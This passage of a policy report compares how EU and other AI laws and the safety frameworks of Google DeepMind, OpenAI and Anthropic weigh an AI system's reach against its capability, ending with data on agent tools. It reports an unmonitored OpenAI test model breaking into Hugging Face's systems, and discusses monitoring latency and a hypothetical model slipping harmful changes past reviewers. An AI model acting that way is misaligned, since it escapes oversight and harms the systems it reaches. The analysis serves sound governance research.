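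Muruaga's rules, by contrast, only allow scopes to narrow once a session has begun. This makes the agent's reach predictable, but an agent that finds halfway through a task that it needs another folder has to stop or start again.

Access can change without any request from the agent. A platform may redefine a role or a scope, and a tool's provider may alter what the tool does after a user has approved it. Jarmak recommends testing permissions again after every such change. The agent should fail if it attempts a forbidden change with its ordinary credentials. With temporary extra credentials, it should succeed at the one approved action and still fail at related ones, such as deleting the service it has permission to update.

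## How do AI laws and government guidance count reach?

An organisation can retest an agent's permissions whenever they change, but a law has to sort AI systems and models into tiers that a company can work out in advance, often before anyone has connected the system to anything. Most AI laws therefore start from facts that a developer knows early, such as the system's purpose or the amount of computation used to train it. When lawmakers write about "reach", they usually mean the number of users.

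### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of tiers for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, as all four companies in the running example did with the same language model.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes by which a system can become high-risk. The product route applies when the AI is a product covered by a listed EU product law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples. Physical reach counts indirectly on this route. A class IIb infusion pump needs assessment by a notified body, so the AI that controls it is high-risk. The delivery robot may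 fall outside this route, however far it travels, if its language model only plans deliveries and so doesn't ensure a safety function under the Machinery Regulation.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call a system's intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether it falls on the list. A system stays on the list even if a person approves each decision. A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task, but never for one that profiles people.

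This test does not consider network reach. An assistant that ranks twelve applicants for a bakery job is high-risk, but one that can read, change and delete every file in a company of 40,000 people is not, provided its purpose is ordinary office work. The draft guidelines also exclude a tool that rates only the creditworthiness of companies from the high-risk list, even though wrongly refusing credit to a large employer could put its staff out of work.

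Article 7 requires the Commission to consider factors related to reach before it adds a use to the list: how widely people use such systems, how many people a harm could affect, how autonomously the systems act and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The Commission can use these factors to add a whole category of use, but they don't distinguish a system with wide access from one with narrow access within that category.

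The guidelines do address one way of hiding a system's effects, which is splitting the work among several systems. AI systems that together influence a decision on the list count as one system, and the European Commission extends this to agents that work through linked actions. A recruitment company can't avoid the high-risk tier by assigning CVs, scoring and rejection letters to separate agents. The rule depends on the agents' shared purpose rather than their combined access, so fifty linked agents with no listed purpose fall outside it.

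### Compute, capability and 10,000 businesses

The strictest tier for general-purpose models is "systemic risk", which covers models with "high-impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

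Training compute doesn't measure how many people or systems a model is connected to. Suppose one model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and has fifty million users and access to their bank accounts. Another took 1.1 × 10^25, and its developer sells it to three universities through a plain chat window. Only the second meets the presumption. The developer of the first could connect it to ten times as many accounts without increasing its training compute.

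Reach can still enter through designation. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account, and a copy from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, shows three relevant entries:

- **Point (e)** covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to.
- **Point (f)** covers a high impact on the EU market due to reach. The law presumes this once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.
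- **Point (g)** is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

The Act therefore treats network reach as part of capability, much as the Singapore researchers' framework did, and reserves the word "reach" for distribution. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise states that systemic risk increases with capabilities and reach, and lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence that risk.

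The two presumptions also have different effects. Passing 10^25 operations puts a model in the tier unless its provider can show that it doesn't belong there. Passing 10,000 businesses settles only point (f), and the Commission must still weigh the other criteria and decide whether the model belongs in the tier. The business count is also crude, because it rises by one whether the new customer is a café that uses the model to write menus, a grid operator that uses it to balance the electricity supply, or a company whose app has five million users.

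Whether reach alone could justify designation is less clear. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and lists reach as one way such a risk can significantly affect the market. But recital 111 treats either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact due to reach as sufficient. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a provider designated mainly for its user numbers would have grounds to challenge the designation in court. Autonomy and tool use have clearer support, since the European Commission states in its published answers to questions about the Act that the level of either "can be decisive" in a designation.

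### Who counts as a user?

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way for a regulator to measure reach. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a prompt. It excludes people who only read an article the model wrote or whose mail goes through an AI spam filter, because counting them would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

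The definition suits the harm that concerns Röttger and colleagues. A widely used model with a slight political or cultural bias could shift what a society believes, even though each conversation seems trivial. This could happen without a frontier model or any misuse. They think such harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are almost certainly happening already.

The same definition works badly for the infusion pump. It would count none of ten thousand patients on ten thousand pumps, because none of them types anything. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave out deployment in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids. Their view that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe is therefore reasonable when reach means how many people chat with a model, but it doesn't cover a faulty update that stops every pump at once.

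Even direct users are hard to count. A developer can easily count the people who log in to its own chat window, but other companies reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If two app companies use the API and have three million and two million users, the developer sees only two customers. The study therefore proposes that every company offering a model to users, through an app or an API, should report its monthly numbers once it passes a minimum size, and that the regulator should add them up. In this example, the total would be 5,000,002, because it includes the two API customers. The true number of people could be anywhere from three to five million, depending on how many use both apps.

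That margin of error matters little if the threshold is in the millions, as the study expects. The alternatives are worse because download counts don't show how many people use a model, and survey respondents rarely know which version their phone app uses.

### Affordances in the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the systemic-risk tier, its provider must assess and reduce the risks. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter with input from industry and researchers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

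Signatories must look for sources of these risks in a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* uses tool access as its example of an affordance. The Code's appendix also lists access to physical systems, the release strategy, the level of human oversight and the number of users. The appendix therefore covers all three kinds of reach in one list, which is broader than anything in Annex XIII.

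The Code applies to models, not systems, but Samwald and colleagues include the software that others may build the model into, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. They also suggest running another round of lighter tests during the model's life when user access widens or the model gains new affordances. Sharkey and colleagues wanted a similar audit whenever a developer expands a system's affordances. The provider must carry out a full assessment before release and review its safety framework at least once a year, taking into account how it expects people to use its models over the following twelve months.

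None of this moves a model into the tier. If a model falls below the compute line and the Commission hasn't designated it, its developer can connect it to a water company's control room without having to do any of these assessments. Within the tier, reach affects how much work the provider does and what it looks for. Röttger and colleagues, who read the third draft, observed that its main risks all came from frontier capabilities and that it gave user numbers only a minor place. The four risks CSET lists from the final chapter have much the same emphasis.

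### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation and the EU's aviation safety rules, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | New date |
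|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament keeps up to date. The pump and the applicant-ranking assistant are high-risk under the Act's definitions, but because of the delay their providers don't yet have the duties that come with that tier. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

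The substantive changes include a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission had proposed that the office oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models, which would let one authority see both a model's test results and some of its connections.

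The amendments did not change Article 51, so compute and capability are still the main criteria. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo's objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the description also fits the Act's treatment of reach, which stayed the same.

### Tiers based on users, scale or revenue

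Another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, does use reach to decide which services face its strictest rules. An online platform or search engine enters the strictest tier when it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the risks its service poses to society each year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The threshold is the same whether a platform shows posts in chronological order or ranks them with a powerful AI model. Platforms publish their user numbers every six months, and one that stays below the threshold for a full year leaves the tier.

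This works because a platform's operator can count its users after launch. The type of service also matters, since the tier covers only search engines and platforms that spread information to the public. An email assistant with 60 million users would have enough users to qualify, but it would fall outside the tier because a private mailbox is neither a search engine nor a public platform.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by a national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity response centre, comes closest to treating reach as its own dimension. It grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application. Level of intelligence is roughly capability, scale of application is distribution reach, and application scenario can include physical or network reach. A simple model in a hospital and a more capable one in a game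 could therefore get different grades for reasons an outsider can see. The framework is guidance and offers principles for grading rather than a formula. China's binding rules on generative AI apply a related idea by requiring a security assessment from services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which depends more on a service's influence than on its capability.

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI has no legal tiers. Instead, IMDA asks organisations that deploy agents to judge each use by the impact and likelihood factors described earlier. Many of these factors concern network reach, which organisations can check and change before they switch the agent on. The drawback is that organisations assess themselves, and nothing happens automatically if they get the assessment wrong.

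California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not measure a system's reach. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law does measure the reach of a harm, because it defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

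| Rule | Kind of reach counted | Can reach change the tier by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, product route | Physical, through the product's own law | Yes, if it means the product needs outside assessment |
| AI Act, Annex III uses | None directly | No |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Distribution, plus access to tools | Not automatically; the Commission must decide |
| Code of Practice | Physical, network and distribution | No; it affects the assessment |
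| Digital Services Act | Distribution | Yes, for platforms and search engines |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Distribution, and others through the scenario | Possibly; it has no fixed cut-off |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Mainly network | It has no tiers |
| California's SB 53 | None | No |

No rule in the table sets a threshold for network reach, such as a number of outside systems an agent can change. This may be because such a number would mean little, for the same reason that a count of tools means little.

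### When the deployer chooses the reach

Suppose a developer releases a language model with no tools in January. In March a software company builds it into an email assistant for office work. In June a recruitment agency sets its copy of the assistant to rank job applicants. In July a wholesaler gives its copy write access to its stock and payment systems and every shared folder.

In January, the compute total determines the model's tier. In March, the software company has to classify the assistant by its intended purpose before selling it. The assistant isn't high-risk if the company has consistently excluded the listed uses. The agency then changes that purpose. Under Article 25, a business that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider, so in June the agency takes on those duties because of a choice it made as deployer, which neither the model's developer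 nor the software company made.

The assistant's AI Act tier is the same in July as it was in March. The wholesaler has extended the assistant's reach much further than the agency did, but stock control and payments to suppliers aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rule on substantial modification doesn't raise the tier either, because it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. The wholesaler may owe duties under other laws, for instance on data protection.

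The draft guidelines contain a possible remedy, although they apply it only to purpose. If a provider markets a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for companies that mention recruitment or public services in their marketing. The guidelines would not bind courts even when final, and they were still a draft in September, when EPD, a group that works on democracy, discussed them in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026).

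Regulators could adopt the same presumption for reach. A provider would have to assess its assistant with every connection the product supports, except those it had technically blocked. The FDA already takes a similar approach by treating a pump with a USB port as able to connect to the internet. The rule would give the software company a reason to ship the assistant without payment access unless customers request it. But a product with a general-purpose tool, such as a browser, can connect to nearly anything, so almost every computer-using agent would be in the top tier, and the tier would no longer distinguish between them.

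### Should the duty fall on the model, the system or the company?

The case for regulating the model is that a fault in it passes to every system built on it, and usually only the developer can find and correct it. A thousand deployers can't each run a biological weapons evaluation. Such a rule also applies to a small number of companies with the money to comply. Its weakness is that no test of the model in January could have shown what the wholesaler would connect it to in July, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" covers typical connections better than unusual ones.

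Regulating the system puts the duty on the people who choose its reach. The wholesaler knows which accounts the assistant can open, and can remove that access the same afternoon. But it may not know how the model behaves when a web page contains text meant to redirect it, and a firm with six employees is unlikely to find out. There are also far more systems than models, so a regulator could inspect only a small share of the systems.

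One argument for regulating the company is that a model can have wide network reach before it is released, because its developer may give it access to the company's code, computers and staff. SB 53 covers part of this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company-level rule also doesn't need a new decision each time a model is updated. But revenue is a loose proxy for reach. A start-up with $5 million in sales could run an agent inside ten hospitals and fall below the revenue threshold, while a company above it would have the same duties even for a model that hardly anyone has connected to other systems.

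These arguments support splitting the duty according to who has the information. The developer can test capability and propensity, and can list the tools and permissions it assumed in its tests. The deployer can then compare its own connections with that list and assess any that are not on it, which for the wholesaler would mean the payment system. Whoever runs a service can count its users, as platforms already do under the Digital Services Act.

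The main objection is the burden on small firms, which a narrow trigger would reduce. A deployer might have to do an assessment only when it gives an agent power to move money, control equipment or change other people's access. The wholesaler would then have to assess the agent's access to the payment system but not to the shared folders, even though a careless deletion there could also stop its business for a week.

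## How do AI developers' safety frameworks count reach?

Several AI companies wrote safety frameworks for their most capable models before any law required them to. These frameworks define dangerous levels of capability, the tests that detect them and the safeguards that should follow. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws including SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

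Under the AI Act, capability is the main factor in deciding which models enter the strictest tier, and reach matters more afterwards. The company frameworks mostly follow the same order. Google DeepMind's follows it closely and OpenAI's less closely, while Anthropic's makes access part of one of its four thresholds.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on "critical capability levels". The company sets these by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum capabilities the model would need. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Lower "tracked" levels cover harm that would be significant but not severe.

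Before a model's first external release, Google DeepMind normally tests it against these levels. If the model reaches none of them, the company considers its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because it should lack the skills to contribute much to the harms in question. If the model reaches a level, the company adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Reach matters at this stage, since a small private deployment may pose much less risk than a large public one.

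Under Google's framework, a model below every capability level would count as an acceptable risk whether it controlled ten thousand infusion pumps or a hundred thousand. The framework covers only severe risks that come from advanced capabilities, though Google's other safety practices might catch the problem.

Google DeepMind's rule for retesting also focuses on capability. The company repeats the full assessment if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. Connecting an unchanged model to a payment system doesn't trigger a full reassessment under this rule. However, the company tries to test models with the kind of supporting software that others are likely to build around them, so it counts some future tools as part of the model's capability.

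The usual order has two exceptions. First, Google DeepMind may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a capability level. Small distribution reach then makes the capability test unnecessary. The second exception is a level for AI research, which a model reaches when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model that has been kept in storage and never used can't reach that level, however capable it is.

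Decisions about deployment depend heavily on the company's judgment. The framework doesn't specify how many users a release can have and still count as small. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders can read the definition of a capability level, but they can't predict how much a wider release would count against a model that had reached it.

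### OpenAI's thresholds assume that someone supplies the tools

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. OpenAI tests for these capabilities directly, and the framework does not depend on the legal compute thresholds used in OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties.

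Two of the Critical thresholds refer to tools. In biology, a model qualifies if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. It also qualifies if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention.

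These thresholds depend on what a model could do if someone supplied the tools, whether or not anyone has, so they are close to what Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capability. A model could be rated Critical in biology while running on an isolated computer with no access to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI applied the cybersecurity threshold to its model Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out a Critical rating. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, saying Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Astra would get the same rating whether OpenAI kept it disconnected or gave it to every customer, but it would need very different safeguards.

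OpenAI also counts reach in ways that Google DeepMind does not. A significant change in how a model is deployed can require a new assessment even if the model is unchanged. Examples include adding major new features, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), and releasing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The change has to be large enough that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Giving an AI office assistant access to bank payments might qualify, but giving it access to one more calendar probably wouldn't.

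A model meets the High threshold for self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That impact depends partly on how many researchers use the model and what they let it do. If only five people had access, the model would have little actual effect on the company, although OpenAI could reasonably interpret the threshold to include the impact it would have with wider access.

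Once a model has reached a threshold, restricting its reach counts as a safeguard. OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model couldn't cause harm because its permissions and the system's design block the output channels it would need. These restrictions don't lower the model's capability rating. The company states in its change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, which assumes that risk and capability can vary separately.

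### Monitoring a model whose skill was underestimated

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

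OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A weakness of using estimated capability to decide what to monitor is that an underestimate also removes the protection against that error. A rule that required monitoring for every model with tools would not have depended on the estimate. But a rule that applied only to models with known internet access could still have missed a model that found its own way onto the internet.

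The new requirements are based on both capability and access. They apply to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as the model Sol. Since 7 August, they have also applied whenever Astra runs with tools. The monitor samples every token (a small unit of text) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to computing costs, so monitoring everything would be expensive.

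In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When employees use a model internally, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When outsiders use it, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. Each stage lets the model affect more people and systems, so reach largely determines the order of the safeguards, although capability sets the tier.

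日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction.

A model that makes one tool call per second can make 35 calls before the stop takes effect, but 1,800 before an alert that takes the full 30 minutes. A quick stop is therefore a poor substitute for limiting what those calls can affect.

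### Anthropic puts access in the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons and depend on capability. The other two depend partly on how people use a system.

A system meets the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings only if people rely heavily on it, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and deceive people. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

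If Anthropic removed the access, the system would no longer meet this definition, even with the same skills. Reach therefore helps set the tier, contrary to the usual pattern. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use extensively in their own work, because these could interfere with the training of later models or with evidence about their safety. Such a system may have only a few thousand users, but its network reach matters more here than its distribution reach.

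The fourth threshold concerns automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is a test of capability. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. A company can expect such a doubling only if it also expects to give the models substantial work and computing power, so this second test depends on how much the models are used as well as on their capability.

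The misalignment threshold is harder to apply than a capability test because Anthropic does not define "extensive" access or heavy reliance with numbers. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether a coding agent has extensive access if it can propose changes to the training software but needs a person to approve them.

Including reach in the threshold affects what Anthropic has to explain more than what it has to do. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For misalignment, it plans to publish Risk Reports on its models' capabilities, propensities and monitoring, and on the overall risk.

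Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model to the public, or if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. New connections alone don't trigger an extra analysis for a public model, so if Anthropic gave one a powerful new tool the day after a report, readers might wait six months for the next full assessment.

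The three companies also treat internal use, customers and weights differently:

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Extra safeguards for high-risk uses, such as building security infrastructure, once a model reaches a research or misalignment level | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use of models with High cyber capability | Can help put a system over the misalignment threshold |
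| Access for customers | A small private release may count as lower risk | Limiting access to trusted users can count as a safeguard | Trusted users can get exemptions from some filters |
| Model weights | May publish them if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks | Plans to publish can require a new assessment and tests with fine-tuning | Requires protection against theft |

### Frameworks that include deployment from the start

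*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual first step in established risk management as defining a system's intended application, operating conditions and boundaries. Rules for medical devices and robots work this way. A frontier developer that starts with a model's capabilities does so before much of this information exists.

Two other frameworks bring deployment into the assessment earlier. The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* considers a model's capability, use case and autonomy. The use case reflects some physical reach, because controlling an infusion pump is a different use from answering questions in a chat window. It reflects network reach less well, because the wholesaler's assistant in the earlier example could have the same use case, office administration, before and after it got access to the payment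 system.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It analyses a risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. If the enabling capability is designing a dangerous protein, the deployment environment might be a sealed test computer or a laboratory where the model can order materials, and the threat source might be a malicious user or the model itself. An assessor has to consider all three factors before deciding how serious the risk is.

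This is closer to treating reach as its own dimension, because the result can change with the environment even when the model stays the same. But a developer of a general-purpose model has thousands of environments to consider and will never see most of them. If the developer assumes the most dangerous plausible environment, the result will often resemble OpenAI's thresholds, which assume that the right tools are available. The approach is more useful for a deployer who knows exactly where the model will run.

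### When limited skill keeps the risk low

Under Anthropic's policy, each Risk Report presents evidence about what the company's models can do and how they behave, describes the safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk from each threat. It also discusses whether the company has crossed any of the thresholds, including the one that depends on access to sensitive assets.

According to Anthropic, the case for safety may be fairly simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations" when misalignment risk first becomes plausible. Later, it will probably need to combine restricted access, code review and monitoring with evidence that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage and don't tend to deceive people.

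Such an argument should give weight to capability, because a model may have access to important code and still be unable to sabotage it without someone noticing. Its limited skill then keeps the risk low, and a rating based only on access would be too high.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capability stops holding as models improve. Suppose an agent can edit the software that trains its successor, but reviewers catch every harmful change it makes. A year later, a better model takes over the same account and can get one harmful change in fifty past them. The account's permissions are the same, but access that seemed acceptable has become dangerous. The company could narrow that access the same day, whereas finding out whether the new model is inclined to deceive people could take months of research.

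The company may be reluctant to narrow access because that would also slow its research. But if neither monitoring nor alignment provides much assurance, restricting access is the main safeguard left once capability is no longer limited.

### What would a limit on perplexity leave out?

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone may fall behind its competitors, while shared rules would let each company know what the others had to do. It did not specify where the first limit should be.

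One suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each actual next token. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

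Perplexity depends only on the model and the text used to test it. It is therefore the same whether the model runs in a chat window or an infusion pump, and it doesn't change if the model's owner adds a browser, a bank account or ten thousand users. This makes perplexity useful for comparing models, but it contains no information about reach.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both just within an agreed limit on capability. One company keeps a single copy in a sealed laboratory, while the other runs ten thousand copies with permission to create cloud accounts and change customers' software. The limit would treat both companies the same. It could also delay the first company's next model, however tightly confined, while allowing the second company to connect its existing model to more systems.

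Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks can make it a much more effective agent without making it correspondingly better at predicting text. A better test could correct this flaw and still give the same score to the sealed model and the ten thousand connected copies.

OpenAI could give several reasons for including capability in an agreement, but they don't justify leaving reach out. It proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, and wanted the first safety check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, which could include monitoring its use of tools. Limiting capability also indirectly limits reach, because a less skilled model is less able to find stray passwords or persuade people to give it more access. Finally, rival companies could all measure perplexity on the same text, while they have no comparable test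 for network reach.

### Why do developers test capability first?

The practical argument for this order is that a developer can test capability while it still controls every copy of the model and before customers have connected it to anything. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists testing that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities as one of the features that company policies share.

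A model's reach can change after release whenever a customer installs a tool. If tiers depended on each customer's actual connections, the developer would have to keep reclassifying the same model and often wouldn't know that it needed to. OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions reduces this problem by requiring a new assessment only for changes that make the old one unreliable. But the rule works best for changes that OpenAI makes itself.

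Capability estimates can also go out of date. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model may do, because people keep finding better ways to prompt it and build software around it. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the advantage of testing capability before release.

Another argument is that harm can require a minimum level of skill. If a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, giving it to a million novices won't change that. Google DeepMind's levels depend on this reasoning, since each is the minimum capability needed for a route to severe harm. If a model clearly falls short, developers can skip a long examination of its deployment.

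This works less well for harms that need little skill. Suppose a faulty update makes ten thousand infusion pumps deliver fatal doses. Thousands of deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the pumps could cause them without any advanced capability. OpenAI probably wouldn't track this risk, because it also requires a tracked risk to be "net new", and ordinary software could cause the same accident. The exclusion makes sense for a framework about frontier capabilities, but it means a hospital can learn very little from a model's low tier about whether to connect the model to a pump.

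### When anyone can download the model

The case for putting capability first is strongest for models with published weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer, train it further and connect it to any tools they have. The developer can't stop them by closing an account or withdrawing a browser tool, and can't delete their copies. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards built into or deployed with the model.

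When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch off its browser tool for everyone the same day if people start using it for attacks. A developer that publishes the model's weights has to decide before release whether it would be acceptable for anyone to have that capability. It is therefore reasonable to test such a model with fine-tuning and powerful tools, as OpenAI plans to do, even if the developer would never offer those tools itself.

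However, this argument depends on reach. Two models with identical capabilities pose different risks if one is available only through a monitored service and the other is free to download. The risks differ because publishing a model increases its distribution reach and removes the developer's control over its network reach. Tiers based only on capability would put both models in the same tier.

Publication doesn't give a model unlimited reach either. A downloaded copy doesn't include the password to a bank's payment system or a connection to a hospital's pumps, and the bank and the hospital can still refuse access. Those barriers may not help when the user does the physical work, such as making a chemical weapon from the model's instructions. They matter much more for sabotage inside a company, where the model usually needs someone to let it in or enough skill to break in.

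Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction when it decides how well to protect model weights from theft. For models that have substantially accelerated AI research, it recommends the third of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It expects the acceleration to come from models integrated with a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. For models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends the fourth level, because a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen models to develop much more powerful systems quickly.

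## What do usage data and incidents show about reach and harm?

Usage data and incident reports give some idea of what happens after a model's release, whereas developers' frameworks estimate harm beforehand. People are giving AI agents more reach, and in several of the best-known accidents the agent had access that its task did not need. This evidence does not prove that reach matters more than capability, because nobody publishes how many agents have the same access without causing an accident.

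### More tools that act

Stein studied 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 on 19,388 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A language model sorted the tools into the perception, reasoning and action classes described earlier, and people who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads for the 3,854 servers listed in two large software registries.

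| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
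| Servers that can execute payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

The shift came more from what people installed than from what developers offered. Only 36% of public tools are action tools, and general-purpose servers stayed near 21% of published servers while their share of downloads rose. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that can act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. Agents therefore tend to have the most power to change things where built-in limits are fewest, such as on the open web.

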